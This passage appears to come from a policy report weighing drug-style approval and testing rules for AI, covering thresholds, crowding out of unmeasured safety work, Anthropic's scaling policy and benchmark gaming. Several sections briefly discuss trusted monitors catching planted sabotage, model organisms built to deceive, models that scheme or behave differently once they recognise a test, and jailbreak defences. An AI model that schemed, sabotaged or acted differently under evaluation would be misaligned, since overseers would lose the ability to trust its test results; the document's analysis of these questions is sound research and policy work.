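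The delay seemed to arise because neither the agency nor the firm knew what evidence would be good enough, rather than because the new technology was hard to understand. The FDA later published guidance for nine devices on what an application should contain, and approval times for subsequent firms fell by about 40%, or six months. The same problem could arise under AI rules that name a risk without specifying how to measure it. The first developer to train a model with a new kind of ability would have to work out the test with the regulator, and its rivals could then use that test.

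Drug firms face a related problem with new kinds of molecule. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2021) measured how much of its chemical structure each drug candidate shared with earlier ones. More than 15% of new candidates shared over 80% of their substructures with an existing candidate, as the cholesterol drugs Mevacor and Zocor do. Among candidates for the same disease at the same time, a drug one standard deviation more novel was 24% less likely to win approval. But the stock market valued its patents about 10% more, a figure that already reflects the higher risk of failure.

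Novel drugs were therefore better investments on average, but firms still made many near-copies. Krieger and colleagues attribute this to the cost of raising money after a failure. If an ordinary candidate has a 10% chance of approval and a novel one 7.6%, a firm with ten ordinary candidates has a 65% chance of at least one approval, and a firm with ten novel ones has a 55% chance. With forty candidates, the chances are 99% and 96%. A large firm can therefore develop novel drugs with little extra risk of getting no approvals, while a small firm takes on more extra risk and may not survive if every candidate fails. In the data, novel drugs made up 56% of large firms' candidates and 47% of smaller firms'.

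Krieger and colleagues tested the explanation using the introduction of Medicare's prescription drug coverage, which raised some firms' expected income much more than others'. The firms that gained more developed more new drugs, and nearly all of the increase was in novel ones. The new candidates included drugs for children, so the firms were not responding only to demand from older patients.

This is weak evidence against the approval standard itself. Novel drugs may win approval less often because more of them do not work, and the standard is meant to reject those. But the study shows that a low chance of approval discourages a cautious firm even when the project is worth more on average. The same could happen with AI models if a developer had to spend a billion dollars on training a model that might then fail its evaluation.

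### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, American drug firms had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major estimate of what this requirement had cost.

According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), Peltzman projected from earlier market trends that firms would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law, but they introduced 16 after it passed. Introductions also fell by 54% relative to Britain. Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

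If the missing drugs were useless, the law would have steered drug companies' choices as intended, not distorted them. Peltzman looked for signs that the law had removed bad drugs. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after 1962, and new drugs kept their sales no better than they had before the law, when nobody checked whether they worked.

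An essay from the Cato Institute describes policy specialists' response to this study and similar work as "exceedingly chilly". The FDA and others argued that the industry had used up its easiest discoveries. That may explain some of the decline, but it cannot explain all of it, because drug introductions fell much less in countries that could draw on the same science. The projection of 41 drugs a year is also only as reliable as the trends it is based on.

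A more basic objection is that sales reflect what doctors and patients believe about a drug, which may be wrong. Doctors kept prescribing the heart-rhythm drugs tested in CAST until the trial's death counts came in. If people in the 1950s could not tell which drugs worked, steady sales are poor evidence that the lost drugs would have helped them. The fall in the number of new drugs is therefore much better established than the claim that it left consumers worse off.

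Approval costs can also encourage research by keeping out imitators. Generic drugs, which copy drugs whose patents have expired, need approval too, and the median wait in 2015 was 42 months. Mulligan estimates that easing this process discourages innovation, because the original maker loses its profits sooner, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation. A testing rule that delayed AI developers who copy a leading model would similarly prolong the leader's advantage.

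### Heart-safety trials for diabetes drugs

An expensive requirement can also reveal unexpected benefits. The FDA used to approve drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lowered blood sugar, a surrogate for preventing the disease's complications. In 2007 a pooled analysis of trials linked one of these drugs, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. In December 2008 the agency told firms that before approval they had to rule out an increase of 80% or more in heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. They then had to rule out an increase of 30%, usually with a trial that finished after approval.

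The lower limit made the trials much larger. If a drug has no effect on the heart, the number of patients who must have a heart attack or similar event before a trial can show this is roughly:

events needed = 42 ÷ (natural logarithm of the risk ratio to be excluded)²

With two groups of equal size, the usual 95% confidence interval and a 90% chance of success, a trial needs about 122 events to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8 and about 611 to rule out 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, reaching 611 events means following about 10,000 people for three years. A trial that only measures blood sugar can finish in months with a few hundred people.

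A firm with another drug for lowering blood sugar had to pay for such a trial just to show that the drug did no harm. Some of the trials also found benefits. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, which reported in 2015, 3.7% of patients taking empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo. Liraglutide also reduced these deaths. Saxagliptin, however, increased hospital admissions for heart failure. In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the 2008 guidance with less demanding requirements, after the completed trials had found no drug that increased heart attacks and strokes.

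The makers of empagliflozin and liraglutide could advertise that their drugs protected the heart, which gave other firms a reason to look for diabetes drugs that did the same. But before 2008, none of these firms had to run a trial of this size to sell a blood-sugar drug. The requirement probably discouraged drugs that could only improve blood sugar, which a simple count of approvals would reflect, but it also rewarded drugs that could do more, which the count would miss.

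### Approval as a source of trust

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues have argued that strict approval can attract firms to a market by giving buyers confidence in the firms' products. Rogers treats this as the main counterargument to Peltzman.

Approval requirements could leave firms better off despite their cost. In an invented example, a treatment is worth $100 to a patient if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and firms need $60 a dose to cover their costs. If half of all treatments work and nobody can tell which, patients will pay at most $50 and an honest firm cannot stay in business. If approval raises the share that work to 90%, patients will pay up to $90. Approval could then add almost $30 to the cost of each dose and still leave the firm better off than with no rule.

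Rogers's results count against this for established devices, because more firms entered when the FDA relaxed its reviews. But doctors had used those devices for years and had little need for the FDA's opinion of them. Certification should matter more when a product is new and buyers cannot judge it for themselves.

A company can find out which AI model writes better software by trying several on its own work in an afternoon, without a regulator's help. It would find it much harder to check whether a model leaks confidential data or gives sound medical advice, so a trusted test of those properties could increase demand. This argument is weakest for the catastrophic risks that most AI rules address. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, the harm falls mainly on people who never bought the model, so customers have little reason to pay more for one that has passed a test for that risk.

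### Would approval work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether governments could regulate advanced AI the way they regulate drugs. They define approval regulation as a testing requirement combined with a regulator's power to veto what the firm does next. The veto power leads firms to run more tests than they otherwise would and to follow the prescribed methods more closely. Drug firms earn most of their profit from their newest products, so even successful firms have to stay on good terms with the regulator.

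The veto matters because firms tend to neglect studies that they no longer need in order to sell a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the firms had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had agreed to carry out.

They argue that the system depends on conditions that advanced AI may not meet:

- The regulator can identify the product. With AI, customers as well as developers can alter the product after approval, by retraining it or connecting it to new tools.
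- Everyone knows roughly what could go wrong. Researchers have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, whereas nobody can assign reliable probabilities to catastrophic harm from AI.
- The regulator can see the testing and the development. A drug trial involves hospitals and registries, while an AI developer can train and test a model in private.
- An unapproved product does little harm on the shelf. A thief who steals a model's weights can use them at once.

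Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators had no power to block a drug before sale, and the 1962 requirement came more than half a century later. European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standard, so competition between countries did not lead to ever weaker rules.

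*Certified Safe* (2024) supports serious consideration of an approval system for advanced AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) stresses that drug firms have a strong motive to comply because they cannot sell without approval, while large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. On that view, a rule backed only by fines would steer AI developers less than evidence from drug regulation suggests.

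### How AI developers could respond to a threshold

The AI laws now in force mostly use thresholds instead of individual approvals. A threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Suppose that complying with a rule costs $50 million for each model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might expect the compute above the threshold to bring in only $30 million, so it would do better to stop at 10²⁶. A developer that expected an extra $300 million from using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pay to comply. If developers responded this way, models would cluster just below the threshold, with a gap just above it.

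Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were below that threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, but not necessarily the largest ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that the compute total includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

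This does not show that a rule caused Anthropic to train smaller models, and some signs suggest that it did not. Many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer avoiding that threshold would have had no reason to stay so far below it. Anthropic has also proposed a stricter trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said might affect the company more than most other developers because it believes it trains more efficiently (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Computing power is expensive, so a developer that can get the same result with less of it will do so whatever the law requires.

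The disclosure suggests that the threshold already misses some of the most capable models, so a developer can escape some duties without trying to. Deliberate avoidance would also be hard to detect, because laboratories usually keep their training figures secret.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories voluntarily agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer that had reached a limit on loss alone could therefore keep improving its model by spending more on reinforcement learning.

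Developers can also reduce a dangerous capability, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can now download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls the company's account unusually frank for a product launch.

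The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the gain by only about a sixth. The same announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, gives the new model 65.7% on a test of practical coding, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Removing the material evidently did not keep the model from becoming a strong programmer, although the two skills overlap. It may still have made the model worse at legitimate security work, such as finding flaws to repair them.

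No evidence links Moonshot's decision to a testing rule. The company presented it as a way to limit misuse, and Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports it amid wider concern about AI-assisted hacking. A developer that publishes its model's weights also has a reason to act before release, because it cannot withdraw the model later or stop users from removing its safeguards. The case still shows what a developer could do to meet a testing rule, and how much the effect would depend on the threshold. With a limit of 85% on that test, only the version with reduced hacking ability would have passed. With a limit of 50%, both versions would have failed, and Moonshot would have had to reduce that ability much further or cancel the release.

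A third option is to keep the capability and restrict who can use it, and in one case a government caused this change. According to a July 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards, which limited what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed the rollout of ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House, according to the commentary.

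The Cato Institute, which generally opposes this kind of regulation, uses the episode to argue that informal pressure can be worse than a formal approval system. The facts it describes are useful even to readers who reject that argument. The order changed how Anthropic released a model it had already built, but it set no published standard for other developers to aim for. It therefore gave them little guidance about what to build next, beyond a general warning that a very capable model might face similar intervention. Stern's device study suggests that this sort of uncertainty is costly in itself.

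Finally, a developer can choose not to release a model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), charts that Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model the company sells. There is no evidence that a rule kept any of the three off the market. A developer may hold a model back because testing is unfinished, because the model is too expensive to run for millions of customers, or because a better one is nearly ready.

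A rule that applied only at release would still make this option more attractive, because the developer could keep using an untested model internally and sell only weaker models that had passed. The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap because it also covers internal use.

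## Measured and unmeasured safety work: when one crowds out the other

A testing rule can change a developer's safety research as well as its products. If a developer cannot release a model until the model resists a standard set of attacks, it will assign researchers to defend against those attacks. Some of those researchers may come from projects that no test covers, such as finding out why a model behaves well. The test score would then rise while the developer learned less about whether to trust the model.

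Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests measured. Earlier models of incentive pay usually gave the worker a single task, so a reward could only affect how hard the worker tried. When the worker has two tasks, the reward also affects how they divide their time.

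### A two-task example

Suppose a developer divides its effort between task a, which a test measures, and task b, which no test measures. Task a could be resistance to attacks, and task b research on why models behave well. Even without a rule, the developer gains 1 from each unit of either task, because safer models are good for business or because its staff care about safety. A rule then adds a reward of r for each unit of a. The developer's cost is:

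cost = ½(a² + b²) + kab

Because of the first term, each further unit of a task is harder than the last. The number k is positive if work on one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both need the same few researchers, and negative if it makes the other easier, perhaps because both use the same software.

The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

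a + kb = 1 + r

b + ka = 1

Solving the two equations gives a = (1 + r − k) / (1 − k²) and b = (1 − k − kr) / (1 − k²). The table compares no reward with a reward of 0.5.

| Value of k | No reward | Reward of 0.5 on task a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | a = 0.67, b = 0.67 | a = 1.33, b = 0.33 |
| 0 (no interaction) | a = 1.00, b = 1.00 | a = 1.50, b = 1.00 |
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | a = 2.00, b = 2.00 | a = 2.67, b = 2.33 |

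When k is 0.5, the reward doubles the tested work and halves the untested work. The rule does net harm if a unit of untested work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of tested work. A reward of 1 would end the untested work. When k is −0.5, the same reward increases both kinds of work. Whether required tests crowd out other safety work therefore depends on the sign of k, which is an empirical question.

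Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the reward that does the most good overall. For this example and a perfectly accurate test, it is:

best reward = value of a − k × value of b

Each value is what one more unit is worth to the public. If both values are 1, the best reward is 0.5 when k is 0.5, and 1.5 when k is −0.5. The second reward is higher than the value of the tested task because it also encourages the untested one. If b rises to 3 and k is 0.5, the formula gives −0.5, so the public would be better off with no reward. If the developer dislikes risk, the reward should be smaller when the test is noisy, but noise does not change its sign.

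In this model, k depends only on the developer's costs. Research on why models behave well might make test results far more informative for the public, but the developer has no extra reason to do that research unless it also lowers the cost of passing the test.

The example also assumes that the developer would do some of task b without a reward. A developer with no interest in b would do none of it, so a reward for other work could not reduce it. Required tests could therefore reduce unmeasured safety work mainly at companies that already do a lot of it.

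In the most extreme case, the worker can switch effort freely from one task to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why home improvement contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although lateness is easy to measure. A builder could earn such a bonus by neglecting courtesy and attention to detail. If the unmeasured quality is essential, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus.

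An AI laboratory is probably less extreme. In the months before a deadline, it has a fixed number of safety researchers and limited computing power, so k is likely to be positive. Over several years it can hire more people, and tools built for required tests may help with other research. It could also staff the tests with product engineers, in which case the rule would slow product development without reducing unmeasured safety work.

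Assigning measured and unmeasured work to different people can help keep the measured work from crowding out the rest. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong rewards, and another worker the hard-to-measure tasks and weaker rewards. A laboratory could similarly let one team do unmeasured safety work without having to improve test scores. But its managers could still cut that team's budget to pay for the tests.

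### Which safety work is easy to test

Some safety work is much easier to test because it has an agreed right answer, gives quick results and deals with behaviour that current models already show. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes many of the methods in the table below. The ranking, from easiest to hardest to test, is a rough inference from what those methods can show.

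| Safety work | What a short test can show | What would change its place |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | How many requests in a fixed set the model refuses | Harder if harmless and harmful users ask the same question |
| Resisting misuse | Whether known attacks get past the safeguards | Harder as attackers invent new methods |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Whether scores on dangerous topics fall while others hold up | Harder if users can restore the knowledge |
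| Controlling a possibly hostile model | Whether monitors catch sabotage that testers ask for | Harder if models become better at sabotage than testers expect |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | Whether changing an internal feature changes behaviour | Easier with models that contain a known, planted flaw |
| Understanding the causes of good behaviour | Whether the model behaves well in the situations tried | Easier with a theory that predicts behaviour in new situations |
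| Overseeing systems more able than their overseers | Whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one | Easier where someone can check the answer independently |

Refusal is easy to test because a tester can write a thousand harmful requests, run them overnight and count how many the model answers. A second set of harmless requests shows whether the model refuses too much. Resistance to misuse is almost as easy to test, but the result covers only the attacks that testers thought of. Tests of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed also give a clear score. Delaney and colleagues describe a method that reduced a model's score on dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions almost to the level of guessing, with little loss elsewhere.

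In one proposal for controlling a possibly hostile model, a weaker but trusted model checks the stronger model's code for hidden vulnerabilities. Testers can tell the stronger model to plant vulnerabilities and count how many the trusted model finds. The count is useful only if a model acting on its own would plant similar ones.

Some aspects of honesty are easier to test than others. Testers can easily check whether a model repeats a common misconception, but checking whether an answer matches what the model internally represents as true is much harder. Lawmakers may end up dropping requirements that go beyond what anyone can test. Delaney and colleagues note that China's 2023 draft rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped the requirement, probably because no developer could meet it.

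Interpretability researchers can now find some of the internal features that represent ideas such as deception, bias and unsafe code. They can change the model's behaviour by turning a feature up or down, which shows that the feature matters but not how many others they have missed. Planted faults would help because researchers would know what a method should find. Researchers already train "model organisms", simple models with a deliberate fault such as deceptiveness, to test whether safety methods detect or remove it. A method that finds planted faults could still miss ones that arise naturally.

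The causes of good behaviour are even harder to measure, because a model could behave well in every test for several reasons, including recognizing that it was being tested. Some of the worst tendencies may also appear only in more capable models, so researchers may not yet be able to observe them. If a theory of these causes predicted how models trained in new ways would behave, testers could at least score its predictions.

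When AI systems are more capable than the people overseeing them, those people may not understand the answers they are grading. Researchers therefore run experiments in which a weak model stands in for the human and a stronger one for the future system. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how well the supervision works. The results may not carry over if the gap between people and a future system is much wider than the gap between the two models. Mathematics is an exception to the grading problem, since a computer can check a formal proof that no person could easily follow.

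### What laboratories publish

Delaney and colleagues counted papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large public archive for papers whose first author worked at one of the three, then used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to the best-fitting topic. They also considered how regulation might affect a company's interest in each topic.

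| Topic | Papers (of 80) | How regulation might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback in training | 31 | Helps models avoid illegal content |
| Interpretability | 19 | Rules on explaining decisions would reward it, but progress could bring such rules sooner |
| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Regulators may want proof of reliability in cars or surgery |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Laws require them, and companies may want to shape them |
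| Power-seeking | 3 | Hard to regulate directly, since many forms are legal |
| Honesty | 3 | Strict requirements seem unlikely soon |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Too speculative to require |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Could help show that a model is safe |
| Model organisms | 1 | Evidence of danger could bring regulation and legal liability |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Unclear who is responsible for a failure |
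| Control | 0 | No relevant rules known in 2024 |

These figures do not show companies neglecting work that is hard to test. Interpretability, power-seeking, safety by design and model organisms, which are harder to test, had 25 papers, compared with 21 for the fairly testable areas of robustness, evaluations and removal of dangerous knowledge. But most of the 25 were on interpretability, and Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this focus may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than commercial incentives. The balance could therefore change if Anthropic changed its priorities.

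The largest topic mixes work from both ends of the ranking. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the established method of training a model on people's preferences between answers, and debate, an experimental method in which two models argue and a person judges. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour the established methods because they produce benefits sooner and more reliably. If a testing rule led companies to favour those methods even more, a count by topic would not show the change.

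Paper counts also don't measure staff or spending. A company might keep research on attacks private to avoid helping attackers, so the figure for robustness is probably too low. The search also did not cover some DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* surveys generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. About 16% of the companies' papers were on safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Company safety research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of all company papers (67 of 1,527) dealt with high-risk settings such as medicine and finance or harms such as misinformation, versus 6% of university papers.

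Difficulty of testing does not fully explain these gaps. Testers can count factual errors fairly easily, yet only about 24 company papers matched the search terms for errors and hallucinations. About six matched terms for effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. The survey attributes the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to concern about existential risk, which has drawn attention to other topics. The figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that used different words.

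Neither survey isolates the effect of a testing rule. Both end before the EU's and California's rules took effect, so the concentration on testing predates those rules. Companies may have been preparing for regulation, but they also had voluntary policies and commercial reasons to test.

A later survey could still mislead if it reported only percentages, because the share of safety researchers on hard-to-test projects can fall even when none of them leave those projects. For example, a laboratory might have 100 safety researchers, 50 of them on hard-to-test projects, when a rule requires 30 more people to run tests. If the laboratory moves 30 people from the hard-to-test projects, 20 remain and their share falls to 20%. If it hires 30 people instead, all 50 remain, but their share still falls to 38%.

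To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to know how many staff and how much computing power each project had before and after a rule was introduced, at developers the rule covers and those it doesn't. Few companies are close to the legal thresholds, and they rarely publish these figures.

### What a voluntary policy did at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about how a testing commitment affects a laboratory's priorities comes from Holden Karnofsky, an insider at Anthropic. The company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy listed the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies before joining Anthropic, led the change to a much looser version in February 2026. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a personal view of what the old policy had achieved.

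Karnofsky credits Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for such requests. Other teams had to build the classifiers into products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt. Many of these people had other priorities, so some of the effort came from outside safety research. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth all that effort, and asks whether moderate protection on more topics would have been better than strong protection on a few.

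The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to spend more on security overall, but also to concentrate on protecting model weights and limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky worries that this focus may have displaced many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats. This is the multitask problem with a positive k, although both kinds of work were security work and neither was especially theoretical.

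The policy had less effect where its targets were out of reach. The next level seemed to require protection against attacks backed by national governments, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without nearly pausing development. The urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared. In terms of the two-task example, a reward does not increase effort if no realistic amount of effort can earn it.

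Crossing a threshold could also have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the resulting incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. Karnofsky felt that pressure but does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.

This is Karnofsky's account alone, and he had argued for replacing the policy, so he had a reason to emphasize its faults. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did, but not a law. Karnofsky does not say that interpretability or research on oversight lost staff. His account supports the narrower conclusion that a specific target can shift a laboratory's effort, and that some of that effort may come from less visible safety work.

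### Do evaluations help or hinder other safety work?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether evaluations already take too much of the field's talent and money. Critics argue that many of the people and grants that have gone to testing organizations would have done more good in a campaign for binding laws. In their view, a test achieves little if nobody has to act on the result. They add that outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, so criticizing a developer is risky.

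In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht supports evaluations as a policy tool but shares some of these concerns. If developers keep releasing models after alarming test results and no disaster follows, officials may learn to ignore the results. Leicht wrote the essay around the release of OpenAI's o1, when no jurisdiction made a model's release depend on a particular test result. The objection is weaker now that the EU Code ties release to assessed risk, although signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable.

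Leicht also describes crowding out within evaluation. A model that shows a frightening ability 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that shows it half the time, so evaluators who want attention have little reason to do the slower work of measuring how often the ability appears. Developers may even welcome the headline, because it makes their model look powerful.

In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne treats evaluations as a way to decide where to send scarce researchers and grants. If an accurate test found that models often scheme (secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate), researchers should leave other projects to work on the problem. If the test found scheming only because the models were following the testers' instructions, the move would waste their time. Whether a fall in other safety work is a loss therefore depends on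 the quality of the test.

Some researchers reply that even exaggerated demonstrations bring new people and money into the field. Mayne thinks they probably add more resources than they misdirect, but believes that they damage the field's credibility, that the new money tends to keep funding work on the threat that attracted it, and that poor tests make progress harder to recognize.

Critics and defenders of evaluations also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Critics say evaluations leave developers free to release a model until somebody shows it is dangerous. Because testers cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent, critics want developers to show that a model is safe before building or releasing it. Defenders answer that most legal systems allow a new activity until lawmakers restrict it, as American law allowed unproven drugs until 1962.

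Testing requirements can put the burden of proof on the firm rather than the public, as drug trials do. An AI law could do the same, which might encourage the work that ordinary tests neglect. Delaney and colleagues mention a possible rule requiring assurance, perhaps from interpretability, that a model is not deceptive. Such a rule would reward interpretability work. But nobody can yet provide that assurance, so the rule would either stop releases or be weakened, as China's draft requirement on accuracy was.

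Defenders also argue that lawmakers cannot enforce a test that nobody has developed. Karnofsky's experience supports them, since much of the most promising regulation so far has asked companies for something like the policies that some already had, and officials care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry. This is a good reason to develop tests before a law requires them. It also suggests that early laws will favour safety work that companies already know how to measure.

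Some defenders of testing make a stronger case for tests of behaviour than for tests of capability. Developers will make their models more capable whatever outsiders measure, and Delaney and colleagues point out that testing an ability often involves tools or training that improve that ability. How models behave is less settled, so measurement could influence it more. If every developer's model had a public score for flattering its users, no developer would want the worst score, and a reliable score would help researchers see which fixes worked. Anthropic's work on jailbreaks shows that a measured goal can have this effect, although Anthropic set that goal itself.

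New tests of behaviour would also cover some safety work that is currently untested. This shift may already be happening for other reasons. The podcast host Wiblin reports Karnofsky's view that AI safety used to consist mostly of theory and persuasion, with little feedback, but now offers plenty of concrete tasks for people with many skills. Those tasks could attract people who would never have worked on theory, or draw theorists away from it. Surveys of published papers cannot distinguish these effects unless they also track each researcher's earlier work.

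## Training to the test: how a measure loses meaning

A test can predict an outcome well for years and then stop doing so once people work to raise the score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions drawn at random from a large field, and about 60% of the other questions in that field. The developer then trains the next version on those 100 questions. The new version gets 95 of them right, but only 62% of the others. The 100 questions have not changed, but they no longer represent the field because the developer trained the model on them and not on the rest.

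A measure can start out good and lose its meaning once developers train to it. A validation study could confirm that the measure is good while developers are still ignoring it. This differs from the suppression of extra heartbeats, a surrogate that was a poor predictor all along. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists some warning signs: scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and gains on tests without matching gains in use. The essay also cites a US government report which found that testing models before release gets far more attention than how they perform afterwards, so there is little evidence on whether the tests still predict anything.

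Developers can weaken a test by focusing on what it contains, or by running many tests and publishing only the best results. A model can also behave differently when it recognizes a test, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Effort that follows the known questions

Leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores, are a documented case of a measure losing meaning. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data, and Meta identified similar overlap in its Llama 2 report. As Issues in Science and Technology explains, leaderboard gains then became harder to interpret. Some came from abilities that carried over to new problems, and others from little more than familiarity with the questions.

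Keeping the questions out of the training data solves only part of the problem. A developer that has never seen the questions may still know that the test is multiple-choice and in English, and so neglect other languages and longer tasks.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this narrowing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on every task that matters to society, weighted by how often each comes up. The developer wants a high published score. Either may be unaware of some tasks, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator has missed, such as problems it found in private safety tests.

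The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then picks a model, and the evaluator tests it and publishes the score. If the evaluator always uses the same public tasks, the developer gains nothing from the model's performance on any other task. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed test can guarantee the best result for society. Their proof constructs a case in which the fixed test fails, so it doesn't show that every fixed test does harm.

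Their alternative is for the evaluator to draw a task at random from a secret list. The developer then does best by choosing the model with the highest expected score across all the tasks it thinks might be on the list, giving more weight to the more likely ones. These can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator has missed.

In an invented example, four tasks matter equally: coding, mathematics, medical advice and protecting private data. The evaluator can test only coding and mathematics. The developer has 100 units of effort, and its score on each task is ten times the square root of the effort it spends there. Spending 25 units on a task therefore gives a score of 50, and spending all 100 gives a score of 100.

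| Test, and what the developer expects | Effort on coding, mathematics, medicine, privacy | Expected published score | Average over all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test of coding and mathematics | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 71 | 35 |
| Secret test; all four tasks equally likely | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Secret test; coding and mathematics 40% likely each, the others 10% each | 47, 47, 3, 3 | 69 | 43 |

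Secrecy makes the model better for society but lowers its published score from 71 to 50. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had got worse.

The third row shows how much depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most:

4 × B × (distance between the developer's beliefs and society's true weights)

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The distance runs from 0, when the beliefs match the weights exactly, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The limit is loose. In the third row, B is 100 and the distance is 0.3, so the formula gives a limit of 120 points, while the actual loss is about 7.

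If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator can test only coding and mathematics, the situation in the first row applies again. This matters for AI laws that name the risks developers must assess. A secret test of biological weapons knowledge could lead a developer to remove dangerous knowledge across the subject, not just the answers to a published list of questions. But it would give the developer no reason to address a risk that it knows the law leaves out.

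### Noisy scores and leaks

A score based on one random task depends heavily on luck, and averaging over more tasks makes it steadier. If scores on individual tasks have variance σ², the average over k tasks has variance of about σ²/k, as long as k is small compared with the whole list. But if the developer later learns which tasks the evaluator used, each one reveals more about what the evaluator tests.

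Truong and colleagues put a limit on the damage from these leaks. After t rounds of testing with k tasks each, in a world of N possible tasks, society's loss is at most:

4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

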